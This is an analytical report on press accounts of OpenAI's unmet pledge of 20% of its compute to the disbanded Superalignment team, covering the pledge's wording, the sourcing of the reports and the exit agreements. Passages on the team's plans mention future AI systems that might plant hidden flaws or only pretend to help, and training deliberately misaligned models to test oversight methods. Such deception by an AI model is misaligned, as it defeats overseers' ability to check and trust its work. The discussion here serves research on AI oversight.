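# Press reporting on OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of 20 percent of its compute to the Superalignment team

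## The Superalignment team and how it ended

In July 2023 OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, set up the Superalignment team to research how people could keep control of AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. About ten months later it disbanded the team. Within days, Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that share, according to about six unnamed people who knew its work.

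### Compute, alignment and superintelligence

"Compute" is the industry's word for the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips that are expensive and often scarce, so AI companies ration them internally. Kahn reported that OpenAI reassessed its allocation every quarter. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, described computing power as the company's main expense.

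An experiment on a large model usually requires running it many times or training a modified copy of it. A team that can't get the GPUs for this has to shrink the experiment or drop it, so whoever allocates GPUs has a large say in which research happens.

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The standard method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose the best of several answers from a model and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like it. Jan Leike, who would co-lead the new team, told Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast in the summer of 2023 that this works only while people can tell which answer is better. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, wrote code simple enough for a programmer to check. A later model might write a whole codebase and plant a flaw that no reviewer would find, so people could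 not tell whether a system was trying to help or only pretending to.

Kahn defines superintelligence as a hypothetical AI system smarter than all humans combined. This goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system as smart as any person. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced the new team, said that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and that nobody yet had a way to control it. Many experts thought this was exaggerated. Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) lists Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the research leaders who held that even AGI was decades away.

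### The team and its plan

OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of the company and its chief scientist, led it with Leike, the head of alignment, who had come from the rival laboratory DeepMind in 2021. They gave themselves four years, until mid-2027, to solve the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence. Leike told Wiblin that nobody knew how much time there would be, and that four years was an ambitious deadline they thought they could meet. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2023), he said the plan left roughly two years for the open research questions, after which most of the remaining work should be engineering. He also said they would have to tell the public if they missed the goal.

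Half of OpenAI's earlier alignment team worked on the company's current models, mainly GPT-4, and the other half worked on problems that no existing model yet posed. After ChatGPT became a hit, the work on current models spread to other teams and grew to involve more than a hundred people, by Leike's estimate. The second half became the core of Superalignment, which had about 20 people in July 2023. Leike expected it to have perhaps 30 by the end of the year and probably never more than a hundred. Kahn reported that the team had about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it.

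Such a small team could hope to use so much compute because it planned to automate its research. It wanted to build what OpenAI called "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that could do alignment research itself. The team would check that this system was trustworthy, partly by training deliberately misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them, and then run the system on a vast scale. Leike told Filan that the team would grow by adding "millions of virtual people", and that the whole bet was to "turn compute into alignment".

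Leike argued to Wiblin that more chips would also help before that point. One of the team's research directions was scalable oversight, in which one AI model helps a person judge another's output. For instance, a model might point out a bug in a long program, which is much easier for the person to confirm than to find. Giving the assisting model more compute improves the person's judgement. Another direction was automated interpretability, which uses software to work out what is happening inside a neural network. With enough compute, researchers could apply such a method to all of the largest model. Leike admitted that none of the existing techniques was ready to run at scale, so by his account the team would need GPUs throughout but its heaviest use of them was still some way off.

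The team did produce research, including work by a group under Collin Burns on whether a model trained on easy problems would also behave well on hard ones that people couldn't check. The group used a small model in place of the human supervisor, counted the problems it got right as easy, and asked how well a large model could then do on the full set. In December 2023 the team published a paper on experiments in which, in Kahn's summary, a less powerful model successfully controlled a more powerful one.

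### The board crisis of November 2023

By then the team had in effect lost one of its two leaders. On Friday 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, who sat on the board (Fortune, 2023), voted for the firing and told Altman about it. The board's stated reason was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, according to Engadget's *The OpenAI team tasked with protecting humanity is no more*. Nearly 800 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless he came back. Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part, and five days after the firing Altman was chief executive again. Sutskever and several other directors left the board.

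Sutskever stayed on the payroll until the following May. Some reports had him co-leading the Superalignment team remotely during those months, but Kahn's sources said he never came back to work, had no access to the team's research and played no role in directing it after Thanksgiving. They also said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence inside the company to argue successfully for its share of compute. These sources sympathised with the team, and no document could confirm or refute their judgement. But it is plausible that a cofounder and chief scientist had such influence, and that he lost it by voting against Altman.

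The team lost two more researchers in April 2024, when, according to Engadget, OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. The July 2023 announcement lists Aschenbrenner among its contributors.

### May 2024

OpenAI (2024) announced Sutskever's departure on Tuesday 14 May and named Jakub Pachocki as the new chief scientist. Fortune (2024) reported the news the same day.

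Leike's departure is harder to date, because he resigned in one post and explained himself in others, but the best date is the night of 14 to 15 May. The first post consisted of the words "I resigned". Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* dates it to Wednesday 15 May, while Engadget places his exit only hours after Sutskever's announcement. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, in Business Insider, has both men leaving on the Tuesday. These accounts are consistent if Leike posted late on Tuesday in California, when it was already Wednesday on the East Coast. Kahn's account conflicts with them, because he has Leike announcing his resignation on Friday, two days after Sutskever left. That Friday was 17 May, three days after Sutskever left. Leike gave his reasons that day, in a series of posts about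 the company's priorities and his team's struggle for compute.

That same Friday, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reported that OpenAI had "effectively dissolved" the team. The company said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts and, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), that this had begun "weeks ago". Kahn describes a more abrupt sequence, in which Leike resigned and the company then told the remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere. Both accounts could be true if managers had started to reassign the work before anyone told the whole team. But only OpenAI's word supports the earlier start, which suited the company because it made the change look planned rather than the result of two resignations. The reports do establish that by 17 May 2024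 the Superalignment team no longer existed as a separate unit.

Some of the team's members moved to several other teams within the company, according to eDiscovery Today (2024), citing CNBC. Engadget reported that John Schulman, another cofounder, would lead the safety work. By late August, both Schulman and Burns had also left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, told Goldman that about 16 of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI who had worked on the long-term safety of AGI remained. This is one former employee's count, and it includes people outside the Superalignment team. Kokotajlo also said that some former members of the team had moved to parts of the company where they could continue similar projects, so some of the research continued after the team ended.

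### The exit agreements

Most people who left OpenAI that spring said very little about why. On 17 May, Vox published a reason for their silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024). Piper had seen the agreement that the company gave departing staff, which contained a non-disparagement clause forbidding them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach of it.

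Anyone who refused to sign OpenAI's agreement, or signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars. Employees of young technology companies take much of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes theirs, as they work there longer. Confidentiality agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but the California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual", a comment Business Insider repeated. Kokotajlo had left without signing, and confirmed publicly that he had given up his equity to do so.

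After the story came out, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman went further in a post on Saturday 18 May, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and said it should never have been there. He took the blame, called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He said the company was already changing the paperwork.

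Altman's claim not to have known soon came into doubt. The following Wednesday, Vox published leaked company documents that, Business Insider reported, included incorporation papers from April 2023 with Altman's signature. The signature doesn't prove that he knew, since chief executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, declared in a court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices and how involved he was in them. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and the filing was part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

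OpenAI began to release people from the agreements on Thursday 23 May. According to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it freed a majority of past employees from the non-disparagement terms and told them in writing that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. Fortune had published Kahn's report on the missing compute two days earlier. His sources had asked him to withhold their names because they feared for their jobs, vested equity or both.

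## What OpenAI promised and how the wording can be read

Kahn's sources compared what the team received with what OpenAI had promised, so the exact wording of the promise matters. OpenAI made the promise in two sentences that don't quite match, both in its announcement of 5 July 2023.

OpenAI stated the pledge twice in its announcement. In the summary at the top, it wrote that to solve the problem within four years, it was starting a new team led by Sutskever and Leike and dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, under a heading about the new team, the company again promised a fifth of the compute it had secured so far, but added the words "over the next four years" and gave the purpose as "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It also called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to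 contribute, from developing new methods to scaling them up for deployment.

The original wording is well documented. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) repeated the longer sentence almost verbatim the next day, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, copied it into his commentary, *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*. But anyone who wanted to hold OpenAI to the pledge would have needed to know which chips counted, who would get to use them, when, and who would check. The announcement doesn't fully settle any of these points, though Leike's interviews and posts from that summer settle some of them.

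### Which compute counted

OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured "to date", which excluded anything it secured after the pledge in July 2023. Mowshowitz pointed out straight away that this was different from a fifth of future compute, since the company's supply would inevitably grow. He still called the amount "far in excess of anyone's expectations". The limit was therefore visible in the original wording, and OpenAI did not invent it later as an excuse.

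The "to date" limit was also easy to miss. Leike's post announcing the project described OpenAI's commitment as "20% of its compute to date", which is close to the official wording, but in his follow-up he wrote only that "20% of compute is not a small amount". Some press reports blurred the limit too. The South China Morning Post, for instance, dropped "to date" and wrote of compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years".

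"Secured" is the more ambiguous word, because in mid-2023 OpenAI could not get the chips it wanted. A month before the pledge, Kahn (2023), in *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout*, reported that a chip shortage was holding the company back, based on a leaked account of a closed-door meeting between Altman and software developers in London. A company in that position has some chips running and others on order. Suppose the running chips supply 60 units of compute a year and the ones on order will supply another 40. A 20 percent pledge would then be 12 units a year if "secured" covers only the running chips, or 20 if it also covers those on order.

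Leike defined the phrase using the larger base. In episode 24 of AXRP, he told Daniel Filan that it covered everything OpenAI could already use plus everything "we've put in purchase orders for", and he gave Wiblin the same definition. Leike is the announcement's first author, so his account of its meaning deserves a lot of weight.

Leike's definition is still ambiguous, because OpenAI mostly rents its chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a methods paper from a research group that tracks the AI industry, cloud companies own virtually all of the capacity OpenAI uses, and OpenAI reportedly rents most of it on long-term contracts. A contract for a thousand chips over three years secures both a number of chips and a number of hours on them. Leike didn't specify which he was taking a fifth of, and the choice makes a large difference to the size of the pledge.

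### Who was to receive it

The possible beneficiaries were the Superalignment team, everyone at OpenAI working to align superintelligence, and everyone there working on AI safety of any kind.

Someone who read only the summary would probably have taken "this effort" to mean the team. OpenAI introduced the team and the compute in the same sentence, and "this effort" comes right after the names of the two leaders. Later in the announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was looking for researchers and engineers "to join this effort", which in practice meant taking a job on the team. Wiblin also read the summary to his listeners.

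But the sentence in the summary begins with the words "To solve this problem", so "this effort" could just as well mean the effort to solve it. The longer sentence is not ambiguous. In it, OpenAI promised the compute to the problem, and it wrote immediately afterwards that many teams would work on that problem. Leike seems to have been aware of the difference. He started to tell Filan that the 20% would go "to this effort", then corrected himself with "or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". When Wiblin suggested that the new team might have an extraordinary amount of compute per person, Leike said this was the wrong way to think about it, because the compute was "allocated to solve the problem, not necessarily for this particular team". He imagined his researchers developing a method and handing it to another team that was better at running things on a large scale, which might then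 use much of the compute.

The pledge is therefore better read as compute for the problem than as compute for the team. That doesn't mean the team's own share could be negligible. The team was OpenAI's main bet, and in Leike's example the other team has nothing to scale up until the first one has produced a method that works. If most of the compute was going elsewhere, other teams at OpenAI should have been using it to work on aligning superintelligence.

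OpenAI said in 2024 that it had meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company. This is the widest reading, and it fits the text worst. The announcement defines the problem as ensuring that "AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent". OpenAI also wrote that the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse, bias and disinformation. Leike made the same distinction when he told Wiblin that other staff worked on monitoring for abuse and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules.

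Even so, the distinction would have been hard to apply in OpenAI's accounts. Leike told Filan that if his team did its job well, its methods should help align GPT-5, the company's next big model. A product team that used one of those methods to train GPT-5 would have been using GPUs for both superintelligence alignment and a commercial product. OpenAI never explained how it would count such cases.

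### How the schedule changes the amount

OpenAI gave itself until July 2027 and set no amounts for the years in between. An example with invented numbers shows how much the yearly amounts could vary.

Suppose the chips in the July 2023 base can deliver 100 units of compute a year. OpenAI could keep the pledge by using a fifth of those chips for alignment for all four years, which comes to 20 units a year and 80 in total. It could also treat a fifth of one year's output as a fixed budget for the whole period, which comes to 20 units in total, or 5 a year if spread evenly.

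Both are a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured. They differ because compute can mean a rate of work or an amount of work. A haulage firm that lends a charity a fifth of its lorries for four years gives four times as much as one that offers a fifth of this year's deliveries and takes four years to make them. (If the company held all its chips on four-year contracts and counted every hour it had booked, the base would be 400 units and a fifth of it would be 80 again.)

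OpenAI also did not promise to spread the compute evenly over the four years. It could supply 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last and still reach the total of 20.

OpenAI's total compute is growing. If it triples every year, the company has 100 units in the first year and 2,700 in the fourth. The table shows how many units go to alignment in each case, with their share of total compute in brackets.

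| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the company's compute | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, all four years | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 (2%) |
| A budget of 20 units, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| A budget of 20 units, mostly at the end | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 (0.5%) |
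| A fifth of everything, every year | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 (20%) |

When OpenAI announced the pledge, many people understood it as the version in the bottom row, the only one that the words "to date" exclude. That amount is ten times the largest that the wording allows and forty times the smallest.

Tripling is a realistic rate. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), gave the company's compute as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. These figures measure the hardware's electrical power, and newer chips do more work per watt, so computing power grew faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the constant 20 units would fall to 0.3% of the total by the fourth year.

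One of Wiblin's listeners raised this objection in 2023, asking whether OpenAI might be increasing investment in both alignment and more capable models, but much faster in the latter. Leike replied that the right comparison was with earlier spending on alignment, and that the pledge was much more than a threefold increase on that. His comparison is a fair way to judge whether alignment research was getting more resources, but not whether it would keep pace with the systems it was supposed to make safe.

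Filan asked more directly whether OpenAI would keep to 20% as new compute arrived. Leike said that it depended on how things went. His team might need much less than the pledged amount, or it might need a lot more, "and then we have to go back and ask for more". He was optimistic that the team would get more if it had a good plan. Any compute beyond the 2023 base would therefore have to be negotiated later inside the company.

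His remarks suggest that the team would be slow to start using the compute. The post that announced the pledge invited people to join in researching how best to use it, and he told Filan that the team had a lot of work to do before it could use it wisely. His timetable also put the heaviest use late, since he wanted the automated researcher mostly built after three years, which left about a year to run it at scale. This plan would have been consistent with low use in the first year, but not with almost none for three years, since the team had to test its techniques on large models before it could trust any of them.

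The pledge can also be read as a reserve of compute that researchers could draw on when they had a good use for it. Leike came close to this reading when he explained to Filan why a team whose strategy was to turn compute into alignment needed a commitment. He said that with the pledge OpenAI "basically" told the team "Yes, there will be compute to do this". On this reading, the team could use very little compute in a given year without OpenAI breaking its word, as long as OpenAI did not turn down sound requests.

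### What the pledge was worth

The announcement does not specify a number of chips or a sum of money. In his posts, Leike called the pledge the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research in total. He was slightly more cautious with Filan, saying it was "plausible" that the pledge exceeded all other investments combined. When Filan asked why the figure was 20% rather than 5% or 80%, Leike said the pledge had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but that people would have doubted whether the company could keep a much larger one and still train leading models.

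In a 2026 New Yorker article, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the promised compute as "potentially worth more than a billion dollars".

A rough calculation supports the New Yorker's figure if OpenAI was promising a fifth of its chips for all four years. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2023 OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 103,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chips. A fifth of that is about 20,600. Epoch AI's documentation also puts the price of a one-year H100 rental at around $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 during 2024. At $2 to $3 an hour, 20,600 H100s would cost $360 million to $540 million a year, or $1.4 billion to $2.2 billion over four years. If OpenAI was promising only a fifth of one year's output, the pledge was worth about half a billion dollars at most.

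These numbers could be off by a lot. The estimate is for December, so it includes chips that OpenAI secured after the pledge and leaves out chips that were on order in July but arrived in 2024. It also relies on OpenAI's figure of 0.2 gigawatts, which the company appears to have rounded to the nearest tenth, so the true figure could be a quarter higher or lower. Much of OpenAI's fleet in 2023 may also have consisted of older chips, which rent at different prices.

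By the same estimates, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s by the end of 2025, so the pledged 20,600 had shrunk to 1.2% of its compute. Going by the cloud spending that Epoch AI cites, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, a fifth of all OpenAI's compute would have cost about $1.4 billion in 2024 and $3.3 billion in 2025.

Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies on safety. After someone in an online discussion called the commitment huge, he wrote that nobody outside OpenAI knew how much compute it involved and that, with compute use growing exponentially, it "may be quite little in 2027". He thought it would be great if a company really did commit 20% of its compute to safety, and that even 5% would be nice.

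### Who would check

To verify the pledge, someone would have had to know the total that the 20 percent was a share of, choose a unit, and record which jobs counted as alignment. The choice of unit alone can change the answer. A fifth of OpenAI's 2023 capacity was 1.2% of its computing power at the end of 2025, but about 2.1% of its electrical power, because the older chips do less work per watt. Measuring by the number of chips, or by the money spent on them, would give different figures again. OpenAI did not choose a unit, set yearly milestones, or name anyone inside or outside the company to report on progress.

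Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, asked Leike on Twitter how he would know if the project was failing. Leike answered that the team would measure progress on parts of its research plan, see how well aligning GPT-5 went, and watch how quickly the technology developed. He did not mention whether the team was receiving the promised compute.

People outside OpenAI could not have worked out how much compute the pledge covered. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI first disclosed its total capacity in 2025, and its figures were for the end of each year, so they do not show what it had secured in July 2023. Staff may not have found the amount much easier to work out. One of Fortune's (2024) sources on the missing compute said there had never been clear metrics for calculating the 20%.

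## What Fortune reported and how it was sourced

Around 18 May 2024, a member of the Superalignment team told TechCrunch, a technology news site, that OpenAI often denied the team's requests for a fraction of the promised compute, which stopped the team from doing its work. About a day earlier, Leike had written publicly that his team had struggled for compute. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, a forum post collecting the week's news, repeats the claim and attributes it to "someone on the team". As repeated there, the claim rests on one unnamed person and doesn't include amounts or identify who refused the requests.

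Fortune published Kahn's article on the morning of Tuesday 21 May. Kahn had about six sources, all of whom confirmed that the Superalignment team never received "anything close to 20%" of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. He also described how OpenAI rationed its GPUs and named two executives who he said had a part in refusing the team's requests for compute.

That sentence uses the right base for the percentage, but Kahn is less precise elsewhere in the article. In the headline, OpenAI promised "20% of its computing power", and in the caption under Altman's photograph, it committed a fifth of "its computing resources". Neither gives a date, so a reader of only those lines could easily think OpenAI owed the team a fifth of all the compute it would ever have. Kahn also writes throughout as if the compute was promised to the team, although OpenAI's longer statement of the pledge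 promised it for work on the problem.

### How OpenAI rationed its GPUs

Kahn's sources described two ways for a research team to get compute. The main one was the regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. The Superalignment team lasted a little over ten months, so OpenAI would have set the team's budget three or four times. The sources said the team got its compute from this budget and received far less than OpenAI had pledged.

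The other way was flex compute, extra GPU capacity that researchers could request for new projects between the quarterly meetings. If a researcher got a promising result in the second week of a quarter and wanted to repeat the experiment on a much larger model, they would have to request flex compute or wait about eleven weeks for the next budget. The sources said higher-ups routinely rejected the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, were involved in the decisions.

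Kahn does not report how many requests the team made, how large they were, what share OpenAI refused or what reasons it gave. He also doesn't report how OpenAI handled other teams' requests, which matters because it never had enough GPUs for everyone. Kahn's "routinely" and TechCrunch's "often" are both consistent with OpenAI approving some of the team's requests.

A later interview gives some idea of how normal refusals are. In the December 2025 Core Memory podcast episode *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that he and Pachocki review and rank a spreadsheet of about 300 projects every one to two months. They use compute allocation to show staff what the priorities are. Chen said the hardest calls were telling people "this is a project that we just can't fund right now", and that researchers try to make "backroom deals" to get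 GPUs.

Chen was describing OpenAI a year and a half after the Superalignment team ended, when different people ran research and the reviews were more frequent, so his account can't confirm what happened in 2023 and 2024. It does suggest that OpenAI routinely rations compute centrally and turns down many requests, which weakens one part of Kahn's story. If most teams had requests turned down, refusals alone don't show that OpenAI was neglecting safety research or singling this team out. The refusals count against OpenAI because it had publicly promised compute for this team's problem and, according to the sources, was denying extra GPUs to a team that was nowhere near the promised level.

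### What the team published and what it could not do

The experiments the team published in December 2023 were more modest than Kahn's summary, in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested how well a strong model can learn from a smaller, less knowledgeable one, which stood in for the human supervisor.

They began by training the small model on correct answers and having it label a fresh set of examples, which it did with many mistakes. Then they trained the large model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher. Their measure was the share of the gap between the small model and this ceiling that the large model closed despite its poor teacher:

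performance gap recovered = (large model with weak teacher − small model) ÷ (large model with correct answers − small model)

If the small model scores 60, and the large model scores 90 when trained on correct answers and 75 when trained on the small model's labels, the large model has recovered 15 of 30 points, or half the gap.

On a set of 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when taught by a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Adjusting the training to encourage confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 percent and brought GPT-4's performance close to that of GPT-3.5. The method did much worse on the data OpenAI used to teach ChatGPT which answers people prefer, the test closest to the company's alignment work. Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in real systems. The small model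 supplied imperfect training data, which hardly amounts to control.

For the paper, the researchers used models from the GPT-4 family, including GPT-4 itself, so the team had access to OpenAI's best model and enough GPUs to retrain it on many tasks. But they started from models that had already been through pretraining, the stage that uses the most compute, and they listed not needing costly state-of-the-art models as an advantage of their approach. A team could do this work with far less than a fifth of OpenAI's compute. The paper is therefore consistent with Kahn's account, but a team with plenty of compute could also have chosen an experiment that needed little of it.

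Kahn reports that the lack of compute "stymied the team's more ambitious ideas". He attributes this to a single source and doesn't name any of the ideas, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the team had a few large experiments ready to run or a general wish for more GPUs. The refusals look worse if the experiments were ready. The team had always expected to need time before it could use so much compute well, and a research chief might reasonably have refused a request that wasn't ready.

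### Who supports each claim

Kahn's sources agreed on the shortfall but not on everything else. The table lists his main claims and the support he gives for each.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The team never had anything close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023 | All of the sources, about six |
| Higher-ups routinely refused its flex requests | "These sources", with no separate count |
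| McGrew passed on the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions | "The sources", with no separate count |
| Access to compute got worse after the board crisis of November 2023 | Five sources |
| The problems had existed from the start | One source, disputing the others' account |
| OpenAI never set clear metrics for the 20% | One source |
| Lack of compute blocked more ambitious research | One source, apparently the one who spoke about metrics |

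Five of the six sources described a worsening, so the sixth may have been the one who disagreed about the timing. Kahn doesn't say so explicitly, nor does he say whether this was the same person who complained about the lack of metrics.

The sources disagreed about timing less than it first appears. A problem that got worse in November must already have existed in October, and all the sources agreed that the team was never near 20 percent. The five sources and the sixth may have been describing different things, since the team's share could have been low throughout while refusals became more frequent or more painful over the winter. Leike had planned for the team's needs to grow, so demand could have outgrown a flat budget without anyone at OpenAI deciding to cut it.

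But the timing affects the explanation. If the trouble began after November, the most likely cause is that Sutskever lost his influence when he voted to fire Altman. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, paraphrases Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the team, as also placing the change after November. If the trouble was there from the start, OpenAI failed to supply the compute even while Sutskever, one of its most powerful people, was running the team, and the board crisis can't be the whole explanation. It would seem more likely that the company announced the pledge but never budgeted for it.

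The complaint about metrics supports this last explanation. The source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. A finance department can't budget for the pledge until someone decides which version is right. If the source is right, either nobody at OpenAI had decided or nobody had told the team. The account comes from one person, but it fits the public record, since OpenAI never published a schedule or a unit of measurement.

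### Why the sources were anonymous

Fortune's six sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or vested equity. Someone who fears losing a job at OpenAI presumably still works there, so at least one source was probably a current employee. This matters because readers might otherwise suspect that the story came only from former employees with a grievance.

The fear about equity was reasonable, given the exit agreements that Piper had revealed four days earlier. Some grounds for it remained even after OpenAI backed down later that week. The newsletter Transformer reported that it was still unclear whether former employees could take part in tender offers, in which investors buy shares from a private company's staff. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so former employees barred from tender offers might own shares that were valuable on paper but hard to sell.

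The sources' equity also gave them a financial reason to protect OpenAI's reputation. This makes their testimony somewhat more credible, since people seldom invent stories that could lower the value of their own shares. But because the sources were anonymous, nobody could hold them publicly responsible for a false statement, and readers couldn't judge how close any of them had been to the budget.

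Kahn describes his six sources as familiar with the team's work or functioning, so some may have worked alongside or above the team rather than on it. If all six were members, they would have made up roughly a quarter of the team. Kahn also counted at least six AI safety researchers from other teams who had left OpenAI in the months before his article, and any of them might have known a good deal about Superalignment's troubles.

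Anonymity also makes it hard to count the witnesses. TechCrunch's source could have been one of Kahn's six sources, and so could anyone who later spoke about the compute under their own name. Adding up the press accounts could therefore count some people twice.

### How to show that an allocation did not happen

A reporter can show that a company made a payment with evidence of a single transfer. Showing that it never paid is harder, because no single document or event proves it. Reporters usually ask the people who would have received the money. If those people didn't notice a payment, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to notice one.

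The Superalignment team could hardly have missed receiving a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute. Epoch AI's estimate implies that this share would have been about 20,600 H100s, or more than 800 for each of the team's roughly 25 members. The team's researchers would have been running jobs on these chips and would have had much less need to ask for flex compute. So if several people who knew the team's work say that it never had anything like this much, it almost certainly didn't.

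The refusals are useful evidence because people can report events more reliably than an absence. A researcher can remember asking for GPUs, being turned down by McGrew, and abandoning an experiment. Kahn's sources also said the team's compute came from the same quarterly budget that everyone else used. They would have seen a different process if OpenAI had kept a separate reserve for the pledge.

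If the shortfall was large enough, the sources could also have been quite wrong about OpenAI's total compute and still been right that the team got far less than 20 percent. For example, if the team had the equivalent of 1,000 H100s (a hypothetical number, since Kahn doesn't give one), its share of the 103,000 that Epoch AI estimates for the whole company would be about 1 percent. If that estimate were twice the true figure, the share would be about 2 percent. Counting electrical power or money instead of computing power would change the share again, but not to anywhere near 20 percent.

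This argument works better if OpenAI owed a fifth of its 2023 chips in each of the four years than if it owed only 5 percent a year. A team with 4,000 H100s would have had about 4 percent of the base. Kahn's central sentence would be true of that team, because 4 percent is not close to 20, yet OpenAI would have been nearly on schedule. To rule this out, Kahn needed a number, or at least a source who said that the team's share was well below 5 percent. He wrote that the team received "far less" than the pledged compute, which suggests a very low share but doesn't establish it.

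The figures "1% or 2%" in the article are part of the source's example of how OpenAI might have delayed most of the compute until the fourth year, though they are easy to mistake for an estimate of what the team received. No evidence available in May 2024 could have ruled out that schedule, because the fourth year was still more than two years away. Kahn introduces the sources' agreement about the 20 percent with "in any case", as though it made the schedule irrelevant. Their agreement establishes how much the team was getting at the time, but what OpenAI owed by then still depends on the schedule.

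The sources could also see only what happened on the team or near it. If OpenAI had been using a lot of compute to align superintelligence elsewhere, it might have kept the pledge while giving the team little. Kahn doesn't report asking about this. Members of the team would probably have known of any such work, since Leike had expected other groups to scale up methods that his researchers developed. But that is less certain than what they knew directly about their own GPUs.

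### Grievance, gossip and missing documents

The sources had reason to be angry, since OpenAI had just disbanded the team. The Information reported at the end of May that several AI safety experts thought the team's separation from OpenAI's other researchers might have been a problem from the start, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Such a team may come to see every refusal as hostile, even when OpenAI would have refused anyone the same request.

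Resentment of this kind could easily have biased the opinions of Kahn's sources about why OpenAI refused the requests, whether the refusals were fair or whether the blocked experiments were important. It is less likely to have made them mistake a fifth of the company's compute for a tiny share. Lying about the amount would also have been risky, because OpenAI had the records and could have embarrassed the sources and Fortune by publishing the actual figure.

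The possibility that the sources had influenced each other is harder to dismiss. They came from a small circle, and Leike's posts had been public for four days when Kahn's article appeared. The six sources' accounts would be much stronger evidence if each of them had seen the team's budget than if they had heard about it from Leike.

Suppose, for illustration, that each source had a one in five chance of wrongly reporting a shortfall. The chance that all six were wrong would be one in 15,625 if their errors were independent, but still one in five if they were all repeating the same colleague's claim. The real case must lie between these extremes, and Kahn doesn't say which of his sources saw allocations or refusals firsthand.

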